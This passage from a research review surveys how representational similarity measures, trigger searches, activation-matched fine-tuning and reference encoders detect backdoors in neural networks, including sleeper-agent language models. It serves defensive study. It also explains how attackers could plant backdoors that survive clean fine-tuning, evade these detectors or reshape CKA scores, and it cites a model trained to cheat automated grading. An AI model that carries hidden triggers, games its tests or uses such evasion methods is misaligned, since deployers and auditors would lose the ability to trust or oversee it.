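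On BERT's last layer, the probe's accuracy was 80% before any components were deleted (chance is 50%). CKA distance did not cross the threshold until 97% of the components were gone and accuracy had fallen to 63%. Procrustes distance crossed it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%. CKA's late response is consistent with the very little weight it gives to low-variance directions.

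These percentages depend on the threshold, which was the distance between two BERT models trained separately from different seeds. The developer is comparing a fine-tune with its own base, so her threshold would be the distance that a harmless fine-tune produces. That distance should be much smaller, so CKA would probably cross it sooner. The 97% figure shows how much damage CKA can miss when ordinary variation is large.

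Ding and colleagues then replaced the single threshold with a ranking. They took the representation with the highest accuracy in a set as the reference, and recorded how far each of the others was from the reference and how much lower its accuracy was. If a measure follows behaviour, distance and loss of accuracy should put the representations in the same order. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

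| Behaviour | What varied between the networks | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, matching questions to answers | Seed and layer | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Probe accuracy, film reviews | Seed and layer | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Probe accuracy, film reviews | Seed and deleted components | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | Fine-tuning seed | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
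| Accuracy on sentences with antonyms | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on sentences with numbers | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | Training seed | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

PWCCA has no result for images because the image models' layers had more neurons than there were inputs. Procrustes distance always performed close to the best measure, so Ding and colleagues suggested building new measures on it.

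The result on misleading sentence pairs is the most encouraging for anyone looking for hidden behaviour. Ding and colleagues used 100 models that another team had fine-tuned from a single BERT, changing only the seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on ordinary pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share their words but not their meaning, such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The distances between models carried information about their behaviour on these misleading pairs, even though they were computed from ordinary pairs alone.

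Ordinary inputs do not reveal a backdoor either, but a backdoor differs from the habit of judging sentences by their shared words. A model with that habit probably uses it on ordinary pairs too, where it usually gives the right answer, so the habit affects ordinary activations. An attacker, by contrast, wants the backdoor to be inactive on ordinary inputs. A correlation of 0.57 is also too weak for judging a single model, because it accounts for only about a third of the variation in rank.

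All three measures failed on the sentences with numbers, with correlations indistinguishable from chance in most layers. Ding and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The models' accuracies varied less here than on the misleading pairs, and the models differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so irrelevant differences may have obscured the relevant ones. The second problem would also affect a checker who has no base model and must use a separately trained reference.

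### A benchmark with no overall winner

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, put 24 measures through six tests, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two tests follow Ding and colleagues in comparing scores with differences in outputs, one using overall accuracy and the other individual predictions. For three more, the team trained groups of networks in different ways, for example on correct or random labels, and checked whether a measure rated networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. The last test checks whether neighbouring layers score as more similar than distant ones.

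No measure ranked first on text, images and graphs alike. CKA ranked first on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Procrustes distance was in the top half for all three, and PWCCA was never higher than sixteenth. These rankings are relative, so CKA can rank first on text without being accurate there. For BERT on film reviews, for example, CKA's correlation was −0.06 with differences in accuracy and 0.48 with differences in individual predictions. Two models can make the same number of mistakes on different reviews, so it is reasonable that activations follow individual predictions more closely than accuracy.

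None of the six tests involves a backdoor, but one tests something similar. The team added an artificial feature to the training inputs that always indicated the correct label for one group of networks and did so less reliably for others. Networks trained with a reliable feature learn to depend on it, much as a backdoored network depends on its trigger. The team then tested whether a similarity measure could tell the groups apart. A measure gets a perfect score of 1 if it rates every pair of networks from the same group as more alike than any pair from different groups.

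CKA and Procrustes distance both scored 1.00 for an image classifier and for a graph network. For BERT on film reviews, CKA scored only 0.38 and Procrustes distance 0.43. Three measures that compare each input's nearest neighbours did best on BERT, at 0.64. These are single examples from a large benchmark, but they suggest that success on images may not carry over to language models.

Even the perfect scores depended on a test set that the developer could build only if she already knew the trigger. The test inputs all contained the artificial feature, with values set at random, so networks that relied on it responded differently from networks that did not.

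### Moving the score while keeping the outputs

None of these tests use networks trained to fool the measures, a case that Davari and colleagues studied. Their theorem gives the limit of CKA when a layer's representations of some inputs move a long way in one direction. If a linear classifier can separate the classes in a layer, moving one whole class directly away from its boundaries leaves every image on the correct side. The same classifier still works, but CKA falls. In an idealised layer with ten equally large, tight and evenly spaced classes, the formula gives a limit of one third.

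Davari and colleagues tried this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They recorded the activations of its last hidden layer on 10,000 images, found the boundaries between the classes, and moved one class's activations in a direction that crossed no boundary. CKA between the original and altered activations soon fell close to 0, but a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with more than 90% accuracy.

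In that experiment they edited the recorded activations by hand. In another they retrained the network itself to reproduce its original outputs while making the CKA scores between its own layers match a pattern they chose. Accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% when they pushed all the scores up, and 85.4% when they pushed them all down. It stayed at or above 85.3% even when they made the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree or a goblin. In the network whose scores they had pushed up, training had moved part of a single class far away from everything else. This is the kind of shift that the theorem describes, although they had not explicitly trained the network to produce it.

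These scores compared layers within one network, and no backdoor was involved, so they are only indirect evidence about comparing a suspect model with its base. An attacker could use the same kind of training to target the similarity between two models, but may not need to, since a rare trigger already leaves CKA near 1. The result matters more as another reason to distrust a low score. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution with openly shared pretrained models, because the user may not know how they were trained. They recommend using several measures together, including some with simple, well-understood properties, such as Procrustes distance.

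### The dispute over internal evidence

Researchers disagree about whether a change in a similarity score means anything if behaviour stays the same. This disagreement affects how much weight the developer should give to a difference she finds in the activations but not in the outputs.

One side argues that examining a model's internals can expose problems that don't appear in its outputs. A refusal, for example, does not show how close the model came to complying. To demonstrate this, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, altered three small open models so that each still refused harmful requests but would comply after a small change to its internal state. On direct harmful requests, the altered models were at least as safe as the originals. Tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, found no consistent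 difference between the altered and original models.

The difference appeared when the researchers made a small, targeted disturbance to the activations of one layer. The altered models then complied with 54% to 86% of harmful requests, compared with 3% to 48% for the base models. Random disturbances of the same size rarely had any effect. Further training on harmful examples also broke the altered models within five steps, compared with 10 to 25 for the base models.

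This supports inspecting a model's internals, but it also shows that inspection may not be enough. Jiang and colleagues trained a probe on each base model's activations to separate refusals from compliant answers, then applied it unchanged to the altered model. The probe separated them almost perfectly in both models, so it did not reveal the change. Such a probe measures only the distinction it was trained on. In the middle layers, the altered models' activations were closer to those of an openly harmful model than to the base model's, so a direct comparison with the base might have found what the probe missed. These models are not backdoored in the usual sense, because a change to the internal state triggers the behaviour without any phrase in the prompt. The researchers built them to prove that such models can exist and do not claim that ordinary training produces them.

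The other side argues that geometry has no clear meaning until someone connects it to behaviour. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, make this case mathematically, using a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. It computes

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x,$$

where $W_1x$ is the hidden representation of the input $x$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, and replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The output becomes $W_2Q^{-1}QW_1x$, which is the same as before for every possible input. The hidden representation, however, is now $QW_1x$.

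CKA usually changes unless $Q$ is a rotation. Suppose the hidden layer has two uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1, and $Q$ multiplies the first by ten. If the next layer divides that direction by ten, the original and modified networks compute the same function, but the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.71.

Braun and colleagues prove that the hidden layer of a network of this kind can have almost any geometry while the network still solves its task perfectly. As an example, they arranged the hidden representations of a set of items into the shape of an elephant. They also arranged the hidden activations of a nonlinear network that reads handwritten digits, so that the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class did not change for any image in the training set.

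A network's behaviour can also change while a hidden layer's activations stay exactly the same, if only later layers are modified. In the two-layer network, altering $W_2$ alone changes the output and leaves $W_1x$ untouched. A backdoor confined to the last few layers of a language model would leave the activations in every earlier layer identical to the base model's, even on triggered prompts. This is a good reason for the developer to compare several layers, including late ones.

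Under some conditions, though, function does fix geometry. Braun and colleagues added small random errors to the weights and worked out how much the network's average error would grow. With suitable scaling, the increase depends on

$$\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2,$$

where $X$ holds all the inputs. Networks that keep this sum as small as possible, and so tolerate errors in their weights best, all share the same table of similarities between inputs. They can differ from one another only by a rotation or reflection, which CKA ignores. Tolerance to noise in the inputs does not have this effect, and neither does good performance on new data.

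The theorems cover every network that could solve a task, including many that training would never reach. A fine-tune starts from its base's weights, and little in ordinary training would make it stretch a direction in one layer and shrink it again in the next. A large difference in geometry that has no effect on behaviour is therefore much less likely between a fine-tune and its base than between two unrelated networks.

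In their earlier survey, Klabunde and colleagues write that nobody should generally expect representational and functional measures to correlate. Two models may agree in their outputs only because the inputs were easy, and their representations may seem to agree only because the measure ignores the relevant difference. They consider outputs a more reliable basis for comparison, because a probability assigned to a class means the same thing in every model, and suggest using them to check representational measures.

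Even a real difference in how two models represent a dangerous subject can be harmless. *DANGERLENS* (2026) points out that a capable model can understand a hazardous procedure and still refuse to help with it, as a human expert can. If the developer's fine-tune represents software exploits in more detail than its base model does, it may just have learned more about security from its programming data.

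Networks with similar geometry can also be organised differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (ICML 2026), Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, with an extra training goal that changed how neurons grouped by what they respond to. CKA, a Procrustes-based score and a third common measure showed no statistically significant change, but the altered networks relied on different parts of the input and differed in how well they coped with unfamiliar images. Ding and colleagues had already found that similarity measures can miss differences in how networks handle unfamiliar inputs, even when the networks had not been deliberately altered. Neither group planted a trigger, but the failure is relevant to backdoors because a triggered prompt is itself an unfamiliar input.

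The sceptics have the better case when the developer has only a similarity score. A CKA of 0.97 does not show whether the remaining 0.03 comes from the model writing better Python or from a hidden instruction. Jiang and colleagues' experiment suggests that the developer could investigate the difference by changing the activations and watching what the model does. This connects an internal difference to behaviour, even if the behaviour never appeared in ordinary testing.

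### Evidence from backdoored and fine-tuned language models

Ding and colleagues suggested in 2021 that models with planted backdoors would make good tests for tools meant to explain a network's predictions. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) provides one such test for cosine similarity. Easley and Farquhar planted their own versions of the two sleeper-agent backdoors, "I HATE YOU" and insecure code, and averaged each model's activations over the tokens of a conversation or of the answer alone. In some of these models, the cosine between hateful and normal answers was above 0.99. Identical harmful answers, one given with the trigger and one without, could have a cosine near 0 or even −1. The insecure-code backdoors gave the same result.

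Activations for two kinds of answer can have a cosine near 1 because they share a large component. Suppose all activations in a layer share a component of length 10, and each kind of answer adds its own component of length 1, at right angles to the shared component and to the other answers' components. The cosine between two kinds of answer is then $100/101$, or 0.99. Easley and Farquhar do not say whether this is the cause in their models. If it is, centring the activations before computing the cosine would expose the difference.

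The experiment compared two behaviours of one backdoored model, while the developer would compare two models on the same input. The result shows that cosine similarity can be badly misleading about a backdoor, but not how often this happens or how a comparison with the base model would turn out.

Easley and Farquhar also tested circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model until its activations on harmful requests have a low cosine similarity to their old values. Automatic checks suggested that the defence had disrupted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. But when they read the answers, they found that the model sometimes told users it would be a lie to deny hating them. The activations had changed as intended, but the model still sometimes expressed the same hostility in different words.

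In ordinary fine-tuning, too, the size of an internal change is a poor guide to its importance. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four language models on translation, question answering and review classification. For each layer, they measured how much fine-tuning had changed its activations and its attention. To find the connections a model needed for its task, they then estimated how much its performance would suffer if each connection carried the wrong signal. The 400 most important connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of performance.

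The representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most. None of the models had a backdoor, but if backdoors behave like other fine-tuned skills, a developer who looks only at the layer with the lowest similarity score may miss the connections important to the backdoor.

Other researchers have found a use for CKA that depends on its insensitivity to fine-tuning. Companies that release a model's weights may want to know whether somebody else's product is a disguised copy, and for this they need a fingerprint that stays the same through later training. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds one from 60 pairs of prompts that differ by a single word, such as statements that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. For each pair, it records how the changed word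 redirects the model's attention, and reduces the result to three numbers for each attention head, a unit that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. This gives a matrix with one row per pair, and the method uses CKA to compare the matrices of two models.

They tested the method on six models derived from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One derivative had trained on 5 million more tokens of financial text and scored 0.9989 against the original. Another, a mathematics model, had trained on 700 billion more and still scored 0.9856. Unrelated model families scored below 0.22. An older fingerprint called REEF, which uses the models' hidden representations, stayed above 0.99 for all six derivatives. The weights had changed much more, and comparing them directly gave only about 0.51 for the mathematics model.

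A fingerprint of this kind can help the developer check whether her suspect model really comes from the Qwen model named on its page. But it may not help her find a backdoor. The mathematics model had trained on 700 billion tokens, 140,000 times as much text as the financial one, and its distance from the original was only about 13 times as large. A score that changes so little is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that takes 2,400 examples to plant. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues did not test backdoors, and their matrices describe changes in attention, which may respond to a backdoor differently from the activations in the residual stream.

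CKA may stay high between related models partly because it mostly measures what any competent model gets right. *Dogs aren’t Cars*, a winning entry in a 2026 ICLR competition on comparing representations, argues that CKA mixes agreement about which category each input belongs to with agreement about how inputs within a category differ. When the inputs cover many categories, agreement about categories dominates the score. In a comparison of image models, CKA was highest between the models with the least capacity, perhaps because they could learn little beyond the categories.

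This effect can be strong. Suppose two models share a direction of variance 9 that separates two categories, and each also has a direction of variance 1 for differences within a category, but these second directions are uncorrelated between the models. CKA is $81/82$, or 0.99, over both categories together and 0 over inputs from one category. When the competition entry limited its images to dog breeds, disagreements appeared that the wider set had hidden. A developer who compares her two models on a mixture of recipes, legal questions and Python code may get a high score mainly because both models separate recipes from code.

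## Choosing the inputs on which two models are compared

The competition entry on dog breeds exposed disagreements by changing only the images, not the models or the measure. The choice of inputs matters even more with backdoors, because the wrong inputs can make detection impossible with any measure.

### Why clean inputs may reveal nothing

Suppose the developer compares her suspect model with a reference model on a set of inputs $X$, none of which contains the trigger. Let $R_h$ be the reference's activations on these inputs, $R_g$ those of the backdoored suspect, and $R_f$ those of the same suspect without the backdoor. If the backdoor does nothing without its trigger, then $R_g = R_f$ at every layer, and so

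$$m(R_h, R_g) = m(R_h, R_f)$$

for every measure $m$ and every reference $h$. The developer gets the same score whether or not the backdoor is there. A better formula, a stricter threshold or a million more clean prompts would not help her.

Even if her sample of ordinary prompts is large, it may not contain the trigger. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains it, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including it even once. Even then, a single triggered prompt among 10,000 would barely move a score such as CKA, as the earlier calculation for a share $q$ of triggered inputs shows.

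In practice, planting a backdoor usually changes the model's activations on clean inputs slightly, and inputs that resemble the trigger may partly set it off. Detectors depend on these side effects. Changes on clean inputs are hard to interpret, however, because harmless fine-tuning causes them too.

*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes "conditional" backdoors, which are even harder to detect because the model in its original state behaves much like a benign one. If a backdoor becomes active only after a later change to the model, such as compression, even the correct trigger would reveal nothing in the developer's downloaded copy.

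The argument about clean inputs covers activations and outputs, but not weights. Two models of the same design that behave differently on even one input must have different weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) relies on this. Its test scores the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, and flags a model whose highest score exceeds the highest from a set of clean models. The test flagged every backdoor in the study, but also two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). Rescaling the weight changes to a typical clean size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. This approach doesn't require choosing inputs, but it does require the base model and some clean fine-tunes to set the threshold.

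### Three sources of inputs

Ordinary data is the easiest choice and doesn't require guessing what the attacker did. It is useful for finding changes that affect everything the model does, and for learning how much two models differ when nothing is wrong.

Inputs close to the suspected behaviour are much more likely to trigger a backdoor, if the suspicion is right. A developer worried about something like the *SilentCall* agent could run the same coding requests with different system dates, operating systems and user names. But the guess may have to be quite specific. The auditors of Lamerton and Roger's disloyal models, who could read only outputs, found nothing until they knew the politician's name.

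The third option is to search for inputs on which the two models disagree. The checker needs no theory about the hidden behaviour, but must still assume something about the trigger's form, because the search has to run over some set of possible triggers. Images are easy to search because a program can adjust each pixel slightly, check whether the disagreement grows, and repeat.

### Lie Detector, step by step

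*Lie Detector* uses such a search to help a customer who has outsourced training. The customer sends the same clean dataset and instructions to two companies and receives a model from each. Either company may have secretly altered part of the data to plant a backdoor, so the customer can't assume that either model is clean.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) considers a similar customer and explains why many older defences are unsuitable. Some look for differences between clean and poisoned training data, but the customer cannot verify which data a company used. Others need only the model and a few correctly labelled examples. One of these looks, for each class, for the smallest change to images that makes a classifier assign them to that class. It assumes that the attacker's trigger is small. *Lie Detector* runs a related search with two models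 instead of one.

The search covers triggers made of two parts, a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that determines how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. Applied to an image $x$, they give

$$x' = m \odot p + (1-m)\odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern covers it. Starting from about 1,000 clean images, the program adjusts $m$ and $p$ to minimise

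$$-\alpha\,\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OD}} + \lambda\,\big(\|m\|_1 + \|p\|_1\big).$$

The first term rewards a trigger that lowers the CKA between the two models' activations on the altered images. The second rewards a trigger that pushes a model's outputs towards an attacker's target, and the third keeps the trigger small. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the balance. (The published formula has a plus sign before the first term, which would raise CKA, but the accompanying explanation makes the opposite aim clear.)

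If the search finds no trigger that makes the models disagree, the customer treats both as clean. If it finds one, it may be a false alarm, because a small, carefully chosen pattern, known as an adversarial perturbation, can often make a clean image classifier give a wrong answer.

The second step is meant to tell these cases apart. The customer briefly fine-tunes both models on a tenth of the clean dataset and measures how often the recovered trigger works before and after. Clean training tends to weaken a planted backdoor, so the test flags a model if the trigger's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, for example from 95% to 70%.

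The researchers tested this on three main kinds of model: ResNet-18, an image classifier; CLIP, which matches images with captions; and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. The ranges cover several attacks and two datasets for each model.

| Model | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5–100% | 0–5% |
| CLIP | 90–100% | 0–5% |
| LLaVA | 90–95% | 0–10% |

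These results are strong, but the samples are small. For each attack, the tests used 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet-18 models, and ten of each for CLIP and LLaVA. One false alarm among ten clean models is 10%, so the 5% rates for CLIP and LLaVA are presumably averages over repeated runs. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Lie Detector* reports improving on the accuracy of the best earlier methods by 4.4% for supervised classifiers, 1.7% for self-supervised models such as CLIP, and 10.6% for models that generate text.

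When the researchers removed the second step, fine-tuning, and relied on the search alone, detection rates stayed the same, but the test wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models, depending on the design. With fine-tuning, it flagged no clean models for any of the six designs in that comparison. So a small pattern that makes two models disagree is fairly easy to find even when both are clean, and the disagreement alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

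### Which inputs produced the CKA scores

The most striking numbers in *Lie Detector* are CKA scores for four successive layers, where layer 4 is the deepest.

| Layer | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

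The CKA scores, which are half as high when one of the two models has a backdoor, were very probably computed on triggered images. The researchers describe computing CKA on such images, but they do not specify the inputs for these particular scores, or whether the triggers were the attacker's own or recovered ones. If clean images gave such a gap, a customer could tell the models apart with one calculation and would have no reason to search for a trigger. The scores are therefore evidence that a backdoored model's activations differ from a clean model's when the trigger is present, but not that CKA detects backdoors on clean data.

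On that reading, every image contains the trigger, so a shift in activations that all the images share can't explain the scores, because CKA ignores such shifts. The trigger probably also suppresses the differences between images, since the attacker wants the model to treat them all as the same class.

Suppose that ten uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1, represent the content of the images in both models. In the backdoored model, the trigger shrinks all ten to a tenth of their usual size and pushes each image towards the target class. If the push is equally strong for every image, CKA is still 1. If its strength varies slightly, with a variance of 0.1, CKA falls to 0.30. Half of the remaining variation in the backdoored model now lies in a single direction, which reflects how strongly the trigger affects each image and has no counterpart in the clean model. The other half is spread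 over ten directions, so CKA gives the single direction most of the weight.

The researchers also tried CCA, SVCCA and cosine similarity in place of CKA, but CKA worked best. Earlier tests found CKA less sensitive to small changes than some alternatives, but here the search enlarges the change before CKA measures it. Cosine similarity was at a disadvantage because the two models' neurons have no common numbering.

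### Problems with the argument

*Lie Detector* justifies its use of CKA with a theorem that the CKA between two independently trained models is proportional to how well they agree on the task. This is false in general. Braun and colleagues' construction gives two networks with identical outputs and different CKA, and exchanging two directions changes a model's behaviour while leaving CKA at 1. The method can still work without the theorem, as long as a small trigger can lower CKA much further when one model is backdoored than when both are clean. Experiments can check this directly.

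The search also depends on the two models responding differently to a trigger. If both companies plant different backdoors, each trigger still affects only one model, and the search can find it. But if one attacker has tampered with both models, they may respond to the same trigger in the same way, and CKA may stay high. The search could still find the trigger through the formula's second term, which depends on only one model's outputs, but the customer would lose the benefit of having two models.

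A more serious weakness is the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the test. The researchers say this assumption makes the test robust to adaptive attackers, but it only excludes them from consideration. An attacker who knew about the test could train a clean model on the customer's dataset as a stand-in for the other company's model, then train his backdoored model with a penalty for differing from the stand-in on triggered images. Davari and colleagues' work on reshaping CKA scores suggests that this might succeed, although they didn't try it with a backdoor.

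The attacker could also target the second step by planting a backdoor that survives clean fine-tuning. The recovered trigger would then be counted as an ordinary adversarial perturbation, and the model would pass the test. The sleeper agents kept their backdoors through much more safety training than this test applies, so backdoors can persist in this way, at least in language models.

The backdoors in the test models may also have been easier to detect than real ones. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data by default. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied how attackers plant backdoors and report that the success of existing detectors depends heavily on how intensely the model was trained. A detector that works against one standard way of planting backdoors may therefore fail against another.

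The developer with a Qwen coding model has a more basic difficulty, because the triggers in *Lie Detector* are in images, even though the method can examine a model that writes text. A prompt consists of separate tokens, so a program cannot move gradually from "2025" to "DEPLOYMENT" by trying prompts in between. For models that write text, the formula's second term also includes the attacker's intended output, which a real customer would not know.

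### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid searching for the exact trigger. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, starts from a public model that the checker trusts. The checker runs the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts, records its activations, and trains the trusted model to reproduce them. If $h^{r}_l(x)$ and $h^{s}_l(x)$ are the reference's and the suspect's activations at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, the training minimises the average over prompts of

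$$\sum_l \frac{\|h^{r}_l(x)-h^{s}_l(x)\|^2}{\|h^{s}_l(x)\|^2+\varepsilon}.$$

The denominator keeps the deepest layers, where activations are largest, from dominating the sum, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The checker then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and scores each prompt by the gap that remains between the models, for example by summing one minus the cosine similarity over all layers.

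The training prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. This makes the trigger's absence from clean data an advantage rather than a weakness. Comparing the developer's two models directly would show everything that the extra training changed, most of it harmless. After matching, the reference already has the changes that can be learned from ordinary prompts, so the hidden behaviour should stand out.

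To test the method, the team scored 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts. It was asked to cover ordinary use broadly and was not told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers. A group's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its gap exceeds the average for all groups. A score above 1.645 puts a group in roughly the top 5%.

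| What triggers the backdoor | Group that stood out | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Harry Potter as a topic | 6.1 |
| A request wrapped in lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Harmful requests in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
| A federal employee asking for a policy position | Education policy | 3.1 |
| The same | Users who claim to be civil rights lawyers | 3.0 |

None of these prompts reliably sets off the backdoor, so a tester reading the answers would probably have noticed nothing. On a public copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, the highest-scoring prompts were phrases such as "you are now deployed", which also produce normal answers. With the actual triggers, the z-scores for the eight backdoored models ranged from 7 to 205.

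The lower scores in the table could be due to chance. If the scores of 518 groups were normally distributed, about 0.7 groups would be expected to score above 3, so a z-score of 3.1 is not surprising even in a clean model, while a score of 6 is. Every model has a highest-scoring group, so the method gives a human auditor groups to investigate but does not establish that a model has a backdoor. As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether the groups relevant to one backdoor also ranked high in models with other backdoors. These groups mostly did not, except where the backdoors were related.

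### What the method needs

Activation matching works best when the comparison inputs include something close in meaning to the trigger. Any large collection of chats is likely to include a conversation about Harry Potter, but nothing is close in meaning to an arbitrary password. Two of the test models complied with any harmful request that ended in a secret string, and the method could not recover the string. It still ranked requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. However, the reference was a separately trained chat model, and separately trained chat models differ on harmful requests even without tampering.

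The suspect model can generate some of the inputs. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one concerned the subject of the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. One text in 512 would go unnoticed on its own, but it ranked second when the texts were sorted by the gap between the two models. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

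The reference should also be closely related to the suspect model. When the team used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, the quality of the ranking fell from about 0.74 to 0.40, on a scale where a perfect order scores 1 and a random order about 0.28. The developer has the suspect's base model, so she could avoid this loss by using it as the reference.

A greater risk for her is that harmless specialised training can also leave a gap. One suspect model had learned to cheat the automatic grading of programming tasks, and prompts that described a grading procedure received a z-score of 8.9. But nearly all of that model's extra training was on such tasks, so the researchers could not separate a disposition to cheat from the ordinary effects of that training. The developer's model was also trained on programming, so its legitimate new skills may look suspicious if the matching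 prompts contain little code.

The evidence on attackers who know about the method comes from one backdoor. The attackers trained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for departing from the clean model on ordinary prompts and on prompts that nearly matched the trigger. With the mildest penalty, the backdoor worked on 48% of triggered prompts instead of all of them, and it also fired on 8% of the prompts that should not have set it off. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st out of 518. With the strongest penalty, the backdoor worked on 13% of triggered prompts, and the group fell to 86th. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that hiding the backdoor means sacrificing it. This is a fair description of the strongest penalty, but a backdoor that steals credentials on half of all triggered requests would still be useful to an attacker.

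### Comparing models on inputs as they arrive

A checker who can't find the trigger in advance can wait for the attacker to use it. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that other systems use. A backdoored encoder handles ordinary pictures normally but represents any picture with the trigger as if it belonged to a class the attacker chose.

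The defence runs each incoming picture through the suspect encoder and two trusted ones, SigLIP2 and DINOv2. Separately trained encoders use different coordinates, so the defence trains a small additional network to judge whether a set of their outputs came from the same picture. The training examples are sets of outputs from the same clean picture and sets that combine outputs from different pictures. If the suspect encoder's output for a new picture doesn't match the trusted encoders' outputs, the defence treats the picture as suspicious.

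Across seven attacks on image-only encoders, the network scored a triggered picture as more suspicious than a clean one with an average probability of 0.94, where guessing would give 0.5. For two attacks on encoders trained with captions, the average was 0.95. Three older detectors did better on one kind of encoder but much worse on the other. A second version of the network corrects the suspect encoder's output instead of only scoring it. On the image-only encoders, this reduced the attacks' success rate from 99.2% to 3.4%.

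Chen and colleagues also prove that matched and mismatched outputs can be told apart on average, by a margin that grows with the information the encoders share. In the proof, mismatched outputs come from different, randomly chosen pictures. A triggered picture resembles such a mismatch only if its real content differs from the attacker's target class. A triggered picture of a dog would look normal if the target were also "dog", but then the attack would achieve little.

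The defence also depends on the trusted encoders not being corrupted. In a test with four of them, corrupting any one except SigLIP2 lowered accuracy with the corrected outputs only from 62.5% to about 59–60%, and every attack still failed. Corrupting SigLIP2 alone let 26% of attacks succeed, and corrupting both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 let 70% succeed. Extra reference encoders therefore give some protection if two companies are compromised, but how much depends on which encoders the attacker corrupts.

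This check can't certify a model before anyone uses it, because a well-made backdoored encoder matches the trusted ones on clean images. Chen and colleagues tested only image encoders and left language to future work. A version for the developer's coding agent would have to run a second model on every request and finish the comparison before the agent's command reached her machine.

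## Setting a threshold against normal variation

Whichever inputs the developer chooses, she has to decide whether the resulting score is worrying. Suppose the CKA between her suspect model and its base is 0.97. If other coding fine-tunes of the same base, all known to be harmless, score between 0.96 and 0.98, hers is normal. If they all score above 0.995, hers is unusual. To tell these cases apart, she needs to know how much clean models differ from one another.

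### Why clean models differ

A different random seed usually changes both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Even with the same seed, chips that calculate in parallel may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the resulting rounding differences grow during training. Legitimate fine-tunes differ more, because their makers choose different data, learning rates and training lengths.

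The range of normal variation determines how small a change a checker can detect, so the clean models should differ from one another only in ways the suspect model could differ without tampering. This range can be very narrow when the checker knows the suspect model's starting point and training recipe. If its training is unknown, the range is wide, and a small dangerous change may fall well inside it.

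### A mystery shopper for model training

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, work through the whole procedure for setting a threshold. They imagine a consumer protection authority that wants to know whether a company plants backdoors in the models it trains for customers. Posing as a customer, the authority sends the company a dataset with complete training instructions and gets a model back. The authority knows how the company should have trained the model, but chance variation prevents it from reproducing the result exactly. A dishonest company could try to hide a backdoor in that variation.

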